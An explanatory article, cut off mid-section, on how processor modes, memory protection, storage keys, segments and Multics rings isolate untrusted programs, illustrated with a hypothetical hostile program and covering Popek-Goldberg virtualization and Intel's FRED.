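# Hardware privilege separation and memory protection for sandboxing untrusted programs

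## What it means to isolate a program on a shared computer

Hardware privilege separation and memory protection are processor features that let a computer run a program without relying on it to behave correctly. Privilege separation reserves certain operations, such as commanding a disk, for the operating system. Memory protection limits each program to the parts of memory that the operating system has given it. When a program violates either restriction, the processor stops it and passes control to the operating system. Phones, laptops and cloud servers depend on these features because they run software from many sources at the same time.

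Engineers first built protection mechanisms for computers that several people used at once. Lampson recalled in *Protection* (1971) that the aim was to keep one user's malice or error from harming the others, and that designers later saw that the same reasons apply to programs. An *untrusted program* is one whose author, origin or behaviour gives no assurance that it is safe, so whoever runs it must assume it will try anything its instructions allow. A stranger may have uploaded it, or a machine-learning model may have written it.

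### The machine and the programs on it

A *processor* carries out *instructions*, which are very small steps such as adding two numbers, copying a number from memory, or continuing from a different place in the program. It keeps the numbers it is working on in *registers*, a few storage slots inside the chip. MIT's *OS design* (2025), a set of lecture notes on operating systems, uses a teaching machine with 32 registers in each processor core. The notes reduce the core's work to a loop of reading, decoding and executing an instruction, which a short program can imitate.

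Whatever does not fit in the registers is kept in *memory*, a long row of numbered bytes. Each byte's number is its *address*. A load instruction copies a value from an address into a register, and a store instruction copies a value from a register to an address. An address does not show whose data is stored there, and on a machine without memory protection, any program can load from or store to any address it can compute.

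A *program* is a list of instructions, usually kept in a file. Harvard's *Kernel 2* defines a *process* as "a program in execution", so one text editor may be running as several processes at once. The *kernel* is the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privileges. It starts processes, divides the processor and memory among them, and operates the disk and network for them. A process that needs one of these services makes a *system call*, a deliberate transfer of control into the kernel.

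If a program is to run directly on the processor at full speed, the hardware has to check what it does. A core runs one stream of instructions at a time, so the kernel is not running on that core while a process occupies it. As Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) note in *Mechanism*, a textbook chapter on sharing a processor, a kernel that is not running cannot do anything, so it cannot watch the process or interrupt it. The kernel could instead interpret the program's instructions one by one in software, as an emulator does, but it would then have to execute many instructions for each of the program's.

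### Reading, writing and denying service

Lampson sorted the possible harm into three kinds. One party may destroy or modify another's data. It may read or copy the data without permission. Or it may degrade the service that the other gets, for example by filling the disk or taking more than a fair share of processor time, with a crash of the whole system as the extreme case. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of 211 research efforts on dividing software into compartments, give the corresponding properties their modern names:

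- *Confidentiality*: a program cannot read outside its protection domain.
- *Integrity*: a program cannot write outside its protection domain.
- *Availability*: a program cannot prevent other domains from executing normally.

Isolation means all three, but a mechanism can provide one without another. Lefeuvre and colleagues treat integrity as a prerequisite for the other two because a program that can write into the kernel's tables can grant itself permission to read anything or can erase another process.

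Protecting confidentiality and integrity does not guarantee availability, however. Lampson described an idealised system in which processes share nothing and communicate only through messages, so no process can read or damage another's data. But the system has no way to destroy a process or force it to do anything, so a runaway process can waste the machine's resources indefinitely.

The *protection domain* in these definitions is the set of memory and operations that a program may use at a given moment. Lampson chose "domain" over context, sphere, ring and other terms because it had the fewest misleading associations. The permissions in force change when a process makes a system call, because the processor switches from the process's domain to the kernel's, which permits far more. It switches back when the call returns. Lampson drew domains and their permissions as a table called the *access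 matrix*. Each domain has a row, each object (a file, a region of memory, another process) has a column, and each cell lists the operations that the domain may perform on the object, or is empty if the domain has no access.

### What has to be trusted

Enforcing the matrix depends on the *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. "Trusted" here means depended upon, not necessarily trustworthy. According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, the base typically includes the processor package and the software that manages the compartments and, depending on the design, may also include a compiler, the kernel or additional libraries. Designers, according to the MIT notes, assume that user code is actively malicious and that kernel developers are well-meaning and competent, but they also know that kernels have bugs and that any of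 those bugs may create a security hole.

The classic standard for judging such a base dates from October 1972. The US Air Force wanted to put people with different security clearances on one computer, including people free to write their own programs, and it commissioned a panel to plan the necessary research. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel found that no commercially available system was adequate. Their designers had assumed a benign environment, in which violations are accidental. Teams had tested various systems by trying to break in, and the panel knew of no team that had failed.

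The panel favoured the *reference monitor*, in which the system checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. Anderson set three conditions on the hardware and software that do the checking.

- It must always be in the path. If the checks stop for some group of programs, then those programs have become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
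- It must be tamper-proof. A checker that a program can alter gives no security.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied these conditions to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a bounds register, which confined a user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the GCOS III supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, so the hardware did not check every memory access. If the supervisor is counted as the checker instead, the checker and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson also thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that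 the system could be tampered with.

Any large kernel today faces the same difficulty. The conditions also assume that the system identifies each user correctly, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works properly. They therefore don't cover flaws in the processor.

Two design principles, both known since the mid-1970s, turn Anderson's conditions into working rules. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The system must also identify the source of each request beyond doubt. In Lampson's message system, the system itself attaches the sender's number to each message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot change the first number. Complete mediation also calls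 for caution about reusing the stored result of a permission check, because that result is wrong as soon as the permission changes. Processors store such results to save time, so the kernel must discard them when permissions change.

*Least privilege* requires every program to run with only the privileges its job needs. This limits the damage from an error or an attack, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Least privilege is independent of the requirement to check every access. A system can check every access correctly against a list that grants far too much, which allows an untrusted program to do harm using only the access it was granted.

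### Program P and its five attempts

Suppose a computer runs a stranger's program, P, to decompress an image. P may read one input buffer (a block of memory that holds the compressed image) and write the result to one output buffer. It also has its own instructions and some working memory. Every other cell in its row of the access matrix is empty. P is hostile and makes five attempts to exceed these permissions.

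| Attempt | Property at risk | Kind of mechanism that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Read another program's memory | Confidentiality | Memory protection: a hardware check on every address |
| (b) Switch the protection off | All three | Processor modes: the instructions that control protection work only for the kernel |
| (c) Drive the disk controller directly | All three | Device control: the hardware refuses P access to the device |
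| (d) Never give the processor back | Availability | A timer that interrupts P and returns control to the kernel |
| (e) Get the kernel to do for it what it may not do itself | Any of the three | Checks in the kernel's own software on every request |

Processor modes and memory protection isolate an untrusted program only when used together. University of San Francisco's *User Mode I* (2026), a set of course notes, explains why. With processor modes alone, the program can read the kernel's data with an ordinary load, since a load is not a privileged instruction. With memory protection alone, it can replace the table that defines its memory and take control of the machine. The notes also point out that the hardware forbids very little. Arithmetic, loads, stores and jumps all remain legal, and the restrictions do not slow a program that stays within them. The processor does not inspect programs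 or classify them as friendly or hostile, so these checks work the same way whatever a program's origin, which is a strength when the origin is unknown.

Attempt (c) matters because the kernel builds files out of numbered blocks on the disk, and the disk does not check who owns them. The Arpaci-Dusseaus observe that if any process could send requests directly to the disk, it could read or write the entire disk, and the file system's permission checks would protect nothing.

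Attempt (d) requires only an infinite loop. Some earlier systems, including the first versions of the Macintosh operating system, relied on each process to give up the processor from time to time. When a process did not, the user had to restart the machine.

That leaves (e), which hardware in general cannot prevent, because it has no record of which requests the kernel should accept. Suppose P makes the system call that writes data from a buffer to a file, but gives an address inside the kernel's own memory as the buffer's address. If the kernel fails to check the address, it copies its own memory into P's file, where P can read it. Since kernel memory usually includes all the physical memory of the machine, P can obtain the data of any other process this way, which achieves attempt (a). The ordinary memory check may well allow the copy, because the kernel is permitted to read its own memory.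 Security researchers call the kernel in this situation a *confused deputy*, meaning a component that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. This is the gap that Anderson found in GCOS III.

### Containers, file permissions and safe languages

Several other techniques also go by the name of isolation. A *container* gives a program its own private view of files, network ports and the like, while all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Niemi, in *Survey of Real-World Process Sandboxing*, describes their purpose as preventing conflicts over resources and supplying the right versions of libraries, and adds that they do not generally attempt to contain a malicious application. (Confidential virtual machines address the reverse problem, protecting a program from its host.)

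A *file-permission policy* records who may open which file. Niemi notes that the original Unix version accounted for malicious users but not for malicious processes started by trusted users. If Alice runs program P, it has her rights and can read everything she can. This violates the principle of least privilege, and more checking cannot fix it.

Containers and file permissions are rules that the kernel applies when a process makes a system call. They depend on hardware separation, because P can bypass them if it succeeds at attempt (b) or (c).

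A *safe programming language* can replace the hardware checks. If the language gives a program no way to make up an address, and the compiler (the software that translates the program into instructions) rejects every program that breaks the rules, then processes can share a processor safely without modes or separate memory maps. The MIT notes cite the operating system Singularity as an example. However, people can then run only programs written in approved languages and translated by approved compilers, and the compiler joins the trusted computing base. P may well arrive as machine instructions produced by an unknown compiler or without one, and hardware separation works on such a program unchanged.

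## Processor modes and privileged instructions

In attempt (b), program P tried to switch the protection off. The kernel changes the protection settings every time it starts a different program, so the machine must have instructions that change them, but program P must not be able to use those instructions. Processors therefore have a *mode*, internal state that determines which instructions work. All instructions work in *supervisor mode*, but some do not work in *user mode*, and if a program tries to execute one of those in user mode, the processor transfers control to the kernel.

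### A machine in four parts

Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg gave modes an exact definition in 1974, because they wanted to know which computers could run several operating systems at once. Their model simplifies machines of that period, such as the IBM 360 and the DEC PDP-10. It describes the whole machine at any moment by a state S = (E, M, P, R):

- E is the memory, which has q locations. E[i] is the content of location i.
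- M is the mode, either s (supervisor) or u (user).
- P is the program counter, the address of the next instruction. (The letter has nothing to do with program P.)
- R is the *relocation-bounds register*, a pair of numbers (l, b). The running program's memory begins at location l and is b locations long.

An instruction takes the machine from one state to another. Whenever it uses an address a, the hardware applies this rule:

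- If a + l ≥ q, the access traps, because the machine has no such location.
- If a ≥ b, the access traps, because the location lies beyond the program's memory.
- Otherwise the access goes to E[a + l].

Suppose the memory has q = 20,000 locations and the kernel has set R = (4000, 1000) for program P. Address 999 then refers to location 4999, the last one allocated to P. Address 1000 causes a trap, even though location 5000 exists and may hold another program's data. P also cannot reach location 3999, because that would require the address −1.

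### What a trap does

A *trap* is a forced transfer of control from a running program to a fixed routine in trusted software, with the program's state saved. In the model, the hardware copies the current mode, program counter and relocation-bounds register R into E[0], then loads new values for all three from E[1]. The rest of memory does not change. The kernel fills E[1] in advance, normally with supervisor mode, the address of its trap routine, and a value of R that covers all of memory.

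If program P executes a forbidden instruction at address 250 and the kernel's trap routine starts at location 100, the processor saves (u, 250, (4000, 1000)) in E[0] and continues at location 100 in supervisor mode. The kernel can read E[0] to find where the program was. It can then end the program, or deal with the cause of the trap and resume the program by reloading the saved values.

These rules defeat attempt (b). Instructions that load a new mode or a new value of R cause a trap in user mode, so program P cannot use them. P also cannot overwrite E[1] to redirect the next trap, because the lowest location it can reach is 4000. It can trap on purpose, which puts the processor into supervisor mode, but the same step moves the program counter to the kernel's routine, so only the kernel's instructions run with full privileges.

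The model leaves out devices and interrupts, which a real machine has to handle, and does not treat processor time as a resource to protect. Popek and Goldberg noted that, as a result, a program could execute HALT, which stops the machine, without breaking the model's rules. Attempt (d), never giving the processor back, therefore requires a separate defense.

### Privileged and sensitive instructions

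An instruction is *privileged* if, for every pair of machine states that differ only in mode, it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode, leaving aside traps caused by a bad address. One example is the IBM 360 instruction that loads a new mode and program counter. An instruction that does nothing in user mode, without trapping, is not privileged under this definition. It may be harmless, but the kernel is not notified that a program tried to use it.

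Whether an instruction is *sensitive* depends on what it does, not on whether it traps. Popek and Goldberg distinguished two kinds:

- A *control-sensitive* instruction can change the mode or the relocation-bounds register. Any instruction that loads R is control-sensitive.
- A *behaviour-sensitive* instruction gives a result that depends on the mode or on where the program sits in real memory. The IBM 360/67 had an instruction that returned the real location behind a program's address, so the same program got a different answer after the kernel moved it.

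All other instructions are *innocuous*. Additions, ordinary loads and jumps are innocuous because they have the same effect in either mode and at any location.

### Running a kernel in user mode

A *virtual machine monitor*, now usually called a hypervisor, is a program that lets several operating systems share one computer. Each system, called a *guest*, runs in a virtual machine that behaves like the real machine. Popek and Goldberg required three things of a monitor. A guest must behave as it would on the real machine, except for timing and the amount of memory available. The processor must execute all innocuous instructions directly, which rules out emulators. No guest may change its own share of the machine's resources without going through the monitor.

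A guest's kernel is written to run in supervisor mode. In that mode it could take over the whole machine, so the monitor runs it in user mode and records which mode the guest would be in on a real machine. The difficulty is doing this without changing what the guest does. Popek and Goldberg's theorem shows that, on the kind of machine they modelled, one can build such a monitor if every sensitive instruction is privileged.

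The proof considers one instruction at a time. An innocuous instruction runs directly on the processor, and its result is correct because it does not depend on the mode or the location, the only things the monitor has changed. A sensitive instruction traps because the condition requires it to be privileged. The monitor then computes what the instruction would have done on the real machine, applies that effect to the virtual machine, and resumes the guest. Since each instruction leaves the virtual machine in the state that corresponds to the real one, any finite sequence of instructions does too.

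Suppose the monitor occupies the first 10,000 of the 20,000 locations and gives the rest to one guest. To start a program, the guest's kernel tries to set R to (4000, 1000), and the instruction traps. The monitor checks that the request fits inside the guest's share, sets the real register to (14000, 1000), and lets the guest continue. When the program uses address 999, the hardware reaches location 14,999, which holds the guest's location 4999. If the program executes a privileged instruction, the monitor has the guest recorded as being in user mode, so it imitates a trap into the guest's kernel.

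A single sensitive instruction that doesn't trap can break this scheme. The PDP-10 had an unprivileged instruction that returned from supervisor mode to user mode. It is harmless when an ordinary program executes it, since the program is already in user mode. But when a guest's kernel uses it to start a program, nothing traps, so the monitor's record still shows supervisor mode. The monitor would then carry out that program's privileged instructions as if the guest's kernel had issued them. Popek and Goldberg proposed a *hybrid* monitor, which interprets every instruction of the guest's kernel in software and runs only the guest's ordinary programs directly. It works on more machines but is slower.

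The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the only instructions that violate it are ones that reveal a program's real location, the monitor can move itself to the top of memory and leave the guest at the locations it expects.

### Seventeen Pentium instructions

The Intel Pentium, a widely used PC processor of the 1990s, has four privilege levels called *rings*. Kernels run in ring 0, which has full privileges, and ordinary programs run in ring 3. Robin and Irvine (2000) checked all of the Pentium's roughly 250 instructions against Goldberg's list of requirements in *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*. They found 17 instructions that were sensitive but unprivileged.

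Several of these instructions only read protected state. One stores the address of the table that describes the machine's memory segments. The processor has a single register for that address, so a guest's kernel that uses the instruction to find its own table gets the address of the monitor's table. Another copies a register whose lowest two bits hold the current ring. A guest's kernel written to run in ring 0 may halt if it checks those bits and reads 3.

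POPF causes a subtler failure. It takes a word from the top of the stack, a program's area for temporary data, and loads it into the *flags register*. Some bits of that register describe arithmetic results, such as whether the last one was zero. Bit 9 is the interrupt flag, which controls whether devices and the timer may interrupt the processor. In ring 0, POPF changes both the arithmetic bits and the interrupt flag. In ring 3, under the usual settings, it changes the arithmetic bits but leaves the interrupt flag as it was, without raising a trap.

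This is enough to isolate an ordinary program. If program P executes POPF with bit 9 set to zero to block timer interrupts, the interrupt flag doesn't change and the timer still interrupts P.

A guest's kernel may have a legitimate reason to turn interrupts off with POPF, such as preventing interruptions while it updates a list of processes. Because the monitor runs the kernel in ring 3, POPF leaves interrupts on. The instruction also does not trap, so the monitor cannot record that the guest tried to turn them off. The monitor may then deliver a timer interrupt halfway through the update, and the guest's interrupt routine will read a half-changed list. This can crash the guest even though neither its code nor the monitor's contains a mistake.

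Isolating a program therefore requires less of a processor than supporting a virtual machine, and the Pentium met only the requirement for isolation. For isolation, an instruction executed in user mode must not raise the program's privileges or give it access to more memory, so an instruction that silently does nothing is acceptable. A virtual machine also needs a trap every time the guest's kernel tries to read or change protected state.

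Designers have dealt with such processors in several ways. A monitor can examine a guest's code before it runs and replace the troublesome instructions, though this slows the system somewhat and makes it more complex. Robin and Irvine also describe the VAX, a Digital Equipment Corporation computer with four sensitive unprivileged instructions. The developers of a secure monitor for it rewrote the processor's microcode, the built-in program that carries out its instructions, to make it virtualisable. Intel and AMD later added a separate mode for hypervisors to their processors.

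### A system call on x86-64

The kernel needs a safe way to let programs in. On x86-64, the 64-bit successor of the Pentium's instruction set, a program makes a system call with the instruction SYSCALL. Intel's reference entry *SYSCALL* lists what the hardware does, and the kernel's software supplies the rest:

1. The program puts the number of the service it wants, and any arguments, into registers. It then executes SYSCALL.
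2. The processor copies the address of the program's next instruction into the register RCX and the flags into the register R11.
3. It loads the program counter from a register called IA32_LSTAR, which holds the address of the kernel's entry routine.
4. It clears whichever flags the kernel has chosen in advance. Linux includes the interrupt flag, so that no ordinary interrupt arrives during the first instructions of the routine.
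5. It switches from ring 3 to ring 0.
6. The entry routine saves the program's stack pointer, which SYSCALL leaves untouched, and switches to a stack in kernel memory. It saves the other registers, checks the request and carries it out.
7. The kernel restores the program's registers and executes SYSRET. According to the entry *SYSRET*, this loads the program counter from RCX and the flags from R11, and returns the processor to ring 3.

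Only ring 0 code can write to IA32_LSTAR, so the program cannot choose where the kernel starts. Suppose the kernel's routine for writing to a file first checks that the buffer belongs to the caller and then copies the data. If program P could enter ring 0 at any address, it could jump straight to the copying step and skip the check. It might even start in the middle of an instruction, since x86 instructions vary in length and their later bytes can form a different, valid instruction. SYSCALL is safe because it raises the privileges and moves the program counter in a single step, so a program cannot do one without the other. The program still chooses the contents of the other registers, so the kernel has to check every argument, as attempt (e) showed.

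Returning to the program also requires care. An x86-64 address is *canonical* if its unused upper bits are all copies of the highest bit in use. According to the *SYSRET* entry, SYSRET on Intel's processors faults in ring 0 if the return address in RCX is not canonical. By then the kernel has usually loaded the program's stack pointer. Unless the kernel has taken precautions, the fault routine runs with full privileges and saves its data wherever the program pointed the stack, possibly inside the kernel's memory. The kernel can prevent this by checking RCX first or by giving the fault routine a separate stack.

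### Flexible Return and Event Delivery

SYSCALL is one of the ways into an x86 kernel. The processor has traditionally handled interrupts and faults through the *interrupt descriptor table*, in which the kernel lists a routine for each numbered event. This design dates to the Intel 286 of 1982. Each way into the kernel leaves the processor in a somewhat different state, which the kernel's code must clean up.

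Just after SYSCALL, the processor has full privileges but the stack pointer still points to the program's stack. The kernel cannot postpone certain urgent interrupts, and if one arrives then, its handler must not use that stack. Xen's *FRED*, a design note by the Xen hypervisor's developers, calls this interval the "syscall gap". The note describes most of the flaws that had built up in x86 over 40 years as "a fertile source of crashes and privilege escalation bugs".

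Intel's *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED) Specification* (2025) defines a single route that replaces all these routes for every interrupt, fault and system call. The processor enters the kernel at one registered address if the event came from ring 3, and 256 bytes after it if the event came from ring 0, so the entry address shows which ring the event came from. For an event from ring 3, the hardware itself switches to a kernel stack and to the kernel's own data pointer, which closes the gap.

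The processor then writes 64 bytes to the stack. They contain the old program counter, stack pointer and flags, the type of event and, for a page fault, the address that caused it. If this sequence fails partway, the processor restores the old register values before it reports the fault.

FRED has two return instructions, ERETU for returning to ring 3 and ERETS for staying in ring 0. ERETU avoids the danger that SYSRET poses by checking the return address before it loads the program's stack pointer, so a bad address causes a fault while the kernel's stack is still in place.

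The new design also moves one check from hardware to software. An x86 program can raise a numbered event with the instruction INT n. The old table recorded which numbers ring 3 could use, and the processor faulted on the others. FRED delivers them all, and Intel tells operating systems to make the check themselves. The saved record gives the event's type as well as its number, so the kernel can distinguish a genuine page fault from a program that raised event 14, the page-fault number. The Linux kernel documentation's *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED)* explains that Linux sorts each event in software, first by type and then by number. The sorting code is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

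Linux 6.9 added support for FRED, which developers had tested only on simulators at the time, according to Phoronix's *Intel FRED Merged For Linux 6.9 As An Important Improvement*. It stayed off by default until Intel released its first chips with the feature, the Core Ultra 300 laptop processors (Panther Lake). Anvin's March 2026 patch set, *x86/fred*, then proposed enabling it on every processor that supports it. *The first half of the 7.1 merge window* (Corbet, 2026) reports that this became the default in Linux 7.1.

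TechSpot reported that AMD had developed a rival design but dropped it in favour of Intel's FRED. PC Gamer's *AMD's next-gen Zen 6 CPUs will adopt Intel's 'FRED' interrupt handling* describes technical documents that AMD has published on FRED for what is thought to be its Zen 6 generation. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, AMD was due to release the first of its Zen 6 server chips, called Venice, as a 256-core model in the last quarter of 2026 and the full range in 2027.

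FRED can also make programs faster, because the processor no longer reads several tables in memory for each event. Cnews.cz's *Nová zbraň x86 proti Armu* relays tests on Panther Lake in which FRED sped up the database PostgreSQL by up to 48%, a disk benchmark by up to 79%, and the smaller database SQLite by 3 to 4%. The disk result puzzled kernel developers discussing Anvin's patches. Jens Axboe pointed out that the processor could not have been the bottleneck at the speeds measured without FRED, and guessed that power saving might have affected the result. The largest gains may therefore not come from faster transitions alone.

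A guest operating system needs support from its hypervisor to use FRED, because the hypervisor must save and restore the new registers for each virtual machine. *Enable FRED with KVM VMX* (Li, 2025) proposed 22 patches that add this support to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

### Levels on x86, Arm and RISC-V

When FRED is enabled, the processor can't enter rings 1 and 2. This will affect few systems, since most kernels use only rings 0 and 3. (The idea of rings came from Multics, a time-sharing system of the 1960s.) Arm and RISC-V, the other two major instruction sets, arrange their privilege levels as follows.

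| Instruction set | Ordinary programs | Kernel | Hypervisor | Most privileged firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | Ring 3 | Ring 0 | Ring 0 in a separate "root" mode | System management mode |
| Arm, 64-bit | EL0 | EL1 | EL2 | EL3 |
| RISC-V | User mode | Supervisor mode | Supervisor mode with hypervisor extension | Machine mode |

A lower ring number means more privilege on x86, whereas a higher exception level (EL) means more privilege on Arm. On both, a program enters the kernel through a trap to an address that only privileged software can set. Arm processors had separate entry points for events from programs and events from the kernel before x86 added them with FRED.

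Some chips omit some privilege levels. Arm makes EL2 and EL3 optional, and RISC-V requires only machine mode. The simplest RISC-V controllers have only machine mode, so they cannot confine an untrusted program in user mode.

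## Memory protection without page tables: storage keys, segments and rings

User mode does not restrict loads and stores, so the hardware also has to check the addresses they use. The relocation-bounds register in Popek and Goldberg's model gives a program one stretch of memory, all of which it can read, write and execute. The kernel therefore cannot make P's input buffer read-only, or let many programs share one copy of a library while keeping the rest of their memory separate. Designers in the 1960s developed storage keys, segments and rings to express such permissions.

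### Storage keys on the IBM System/360

IBM announced the System/360, a family of compatible mainframes, in 1964. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) lists flexible storage protection among the family's innovations. The hardware divides memory into blocks of 2,048 bytes and keeps a five-bit *storage key* for each block. Four of the bits hold a number from 0 to 15, and the fifth shows whether the block is protected against reading as well as writing. The running program also has a four-bit key, which the processor holds in the program status word along with the mode and the program counter.

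When a program stores to a block, the processor compares the program's key with the block's key. It allows the store if the keys are equal or if the program's key is 0. Loads follow the same rule if the block's fifth bit is on. If that bit is off, any program can read the block. If the processor refuses an access, it leaves the memory unchanged and interrupts the program.

Suppose P has key 5 and a payroll program has key 6. P cannot overwrite the payroll data, but it can read the data unless the kernel has turned on read protection for those blocks. IBM offered read protection as an addition to write protection, so some machines could protect the integrity of data but not its confidentiality. P cannot change a block's key or its own, because the instructions that do so are privileged.

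The keys also apply to device transfers. On the System/360, a unit called a *channel* moves data between memory and a device while the processor does other work. The kernel gives each transfer a key, and the channel stops the transfer if its key does not match that of the memory it is about to use. A disk transfer made for P with key 5 therefore cannot overwrite the payroll program.

Four bits allow only 15 keys besides the master key, so the machine can isolate at most 15 programs from one another. According to IBM's *Storage protection*, the company's later operating system z/OS assigns most of the low-numbered keys to parts of the system and runs all ordinary programs that use virtual memory under keys 8 and 9. z/OS uses keys mainly to protect the system from its users and relies on separate address spaces to protect users from one another.

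Another problem, which more keys would not solve, is that the permission belongs to the block. Suppose the payroll program fills P's input buffer, and P should only read it. If the buffer has key 5, P can write to it. If it has key 6 without read protection, P can read it, but so can every other program. If it has key 6 with read protection, P cannot read it. No setting gives P read-only access and also keeps out programs with other keys.

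### Segments on the Burroughs B5000

A *segment* is a continuous run of memory that holds one logical item, such as an array or a procedure. A program refers to a segment by number, and the hardware finds it through a *descriptor*, a record of the segment's starting address and length.

The Burroughs B5000, introduced in 1961, gave each program a table of up to 1,024 words, the Program Reference Table. *Early Descriptor Architectures* explains that every memory reference went through a descriptor in this table, so the table completely defined the program's domain. To read an array element, a program named the array's entry and supplied an index. The hardware compared the index with the length in the descriptor, and an index past the end of the array failed this comparison. Otherwise, the hardware added the index to the starting address and fetched the word. If the segment was on the magnetic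 drum instead of in memory, a bit in the descriptor caused a trap, and the operating system loaded the segment.

Descriptors protect memory only if the hardware checks accesses against them. The Rice University Computer, begun in 1959, also stored each segment's length in its descriptor, but its hardware did not compare array indexes with that length.

The B5000 used a flag bit to mark words as code or data. According to *The Architecture of the Burroughs B5000*, the hardware would not execute data or alter code unless a privileged process first changed the flag. But descriptors did not distinguish read-only data from writable data. Users had no assembly language and wrote in languages such as ALGOL and COBOL, so the compilers provided part of the protection, as they do in systems that rely on a safe language.

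### Segment descriptors in Multics

Multics, which MIT developed with industrial partners, added permissions to descriptors. A Multics address has two parts, (s, w), which mean word w of segment s. The processor handles each reference as follows:

1. It reads the descriptor base register, which holds the location of the running process's *descriptor segment*, an array of descriptors.
2. It fetches entry s of that array, the *segment descriptor word*. This contains the segment's location and length, along with read, write and execute flags.
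3. It checks that w lies within the segment and that the flag for this kind of access is on. If either check fails, it traps.
4. It uses the location in the descriptor to find word w.

The kernel can describe P's permissions almost exactly:

| Segment | Contents | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | P's instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| 202 | Input buffer | Yes | No | No |
| 203 | Output buffer | Yes | Yes | No |
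| 204 | Working memory | Yes | Yes | No |

A store to (202, 10) traps because the write flag is off. Any reference to segment 205 traps because the kernel has put no valid descriptor there. (P can also read its output buffer, since Multics did not allow write-only segments.)

The payroll program has its own descriptor segment, which can list the same input buffer with the write flag on. Saltzer, in *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, gives this as the reason for putting permissions in the descriptor and not with the data. A single permission attached to the data would not be enough, because two processes may use one segment at once on different processors.

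Multics also used segments as its files. Each file had a list of permitted users, and when a process opened the file, the kernel copied that user's permissions into a descriptor. The process then read the file with ordinary loads, so the hardware enforced the file's permissions on every access. The kernel could withdraw access at once by changing the descriptor. Green (1993) recalls in *Multics Virtual Memory* that the kernel also had to clear the copies of descriptors that each processor cached.

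A segment was the smallest unit with its own permissions, so items that needed different protection had to go in different segments. Each process could have about 4,096 segments.

Read, write and execute flags still give a process only one domain. Suppose user A wants user B to consult a sensitive file only through a program that logs each request. If B's process has permission to read the file, any program running in that process can read it without logging the request. The permissions need to change when the process enters A's program and change back when it leaves.

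### Eight nested domains

*A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes hardware that makes this change. Each Multics process has eight domains, called *rings*, numbered 0 to 7. Ring 0 has the most access, and each higher-numbered ring has a subset of the previous ring's access. A processor register holds the current ring number.

The descriptor of each segment contains three ring numbers, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, which define ranges called *brackets*. If the matching flag is on:

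- rings 0 to R1 can write the segment
- rings 0 to R2 can read it
- rings R1 to R2 can execute it
- rings R2 + 1 to R3 can enter it only at approved starting points, called *gates*. This range is the *gate extension*.

Green gives typical values. An ordinary user's segment has (4, 4, 4), so rings 0 to 4 can read it, and can write it if the write flag is on, but only ring 4 can execute it. The lower limit on execution stops ring 0 from running a user's instructions with full privileges by mistake. A kernel segment has (0, 0, 0), and a segment of gates into ring 0 has (0, 0, 5). Library code that every ring needs has (0, 7, 7) and runs in the ring of its caller.

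The innermost parts of the operating system ran in ring 0 and the rest in ring 1. Rings 2 and 3 held protected subsystems, such as A's logging program, and ordinary programs ran in ring 4. Schroeder and Saltzer suggested ring 5 for an untrusted program borrowed from another user. Programs in rings 6 and 7 could not call the operating system, but they could call gates that a user had provided. For example, a teacher could run a student's program in ring 6 and grade it with a program in ring 4.

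### A call into ring 0 and back

Suppose P runs in ring 4 and all its segments have brackets (4, 4, 4). Segment 30 is a gate segment with brackets (0, 0, 5), and its words 0 to 19 are gates. The gate at word 3 leads to a service that prints a buffer on the user's terminal.

P first writes the buffer's address into an argument list in segment 204. Each entry in the list holds a segment number, a word number and a ring number. P then loads the address of the list into a *pointer register*, which also has a ring number. The hardware never lets that number fall below the current ring, so it is at least 4. Assume it is exactly 4. The call proceeds as follows:

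1. P executes CALL with the address (30, 3). The processor finds that the execute flag is on. P's ring, 4, is above R2, which is 0, so P cannot run this segment in its own ring. But 4 is no greater than R3, which is 5, so P may use a gate, and word 3 is one of the 20 gates.
2. The processor changes the current ring to 0 and continues at (30, 3). It also calculates the location of ring 0's stack from the new ring number, so P cannot supply a false one.
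3. The service asks for the buffer through P's pointer register. The processor takes the higher of the current ring, 0, and the pointer's ring, 4. It checks that ring 4 can read segment 204, then fetches the buffer's address from the list.
4. The processor now takes the highest of three numbers: the 4 from step 3, the ring number in the list entry, and R1 of segment 204, which is also 4. If the entry's number is no higher than 4, the result is 4.
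5. It checks the buffer as if ring 4 had made the request. The buffer is in segment 202, whose R2 is 4, so the read succeeds.
6. The service executes RETURN through P's saved stack pointer, whose ring number is 4. The processor checks that ring 4 can execute segment 201, sets the current ring to 4, and raises the ring number in every pointer register to at least 4.

If P instead gives an address in segment 12, a kernel table with brackets (0, 0, 0), the processor reaches step 5, finds that 4 is greater than 0, and traps. Without the argument check, it would compare the service's own ring, 0, with R2, and the read would succeed. The service would then print the kernel's table on P's terminal, which is the confused deputy problem from attempt (e).

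P would gain nothing by writing a false ring number of 0 into the argument list, because the processor also uses R1 of the segment that holds the list. It uses R1 because that is the highest-numbered ring that could have altered the entry.

The check covers only access, and Saltzer notes that the called program still has to decide whether an argument's value is acceptable. Code in ring 0 can also defeat the check by deliberately lowering the ring number in an address. Even so, the safe behaviour is automatic, whereas the earlier Multics computer, the Honeywell 645, left argument checking to software that contained a security flaw.

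### The cost of crossing and the limits of nesting

Schroeder and Saltzer judged protection mechanisms by four criteria:

- *Functional capability*: the mechanism can meet users' protection needs in a natural way.
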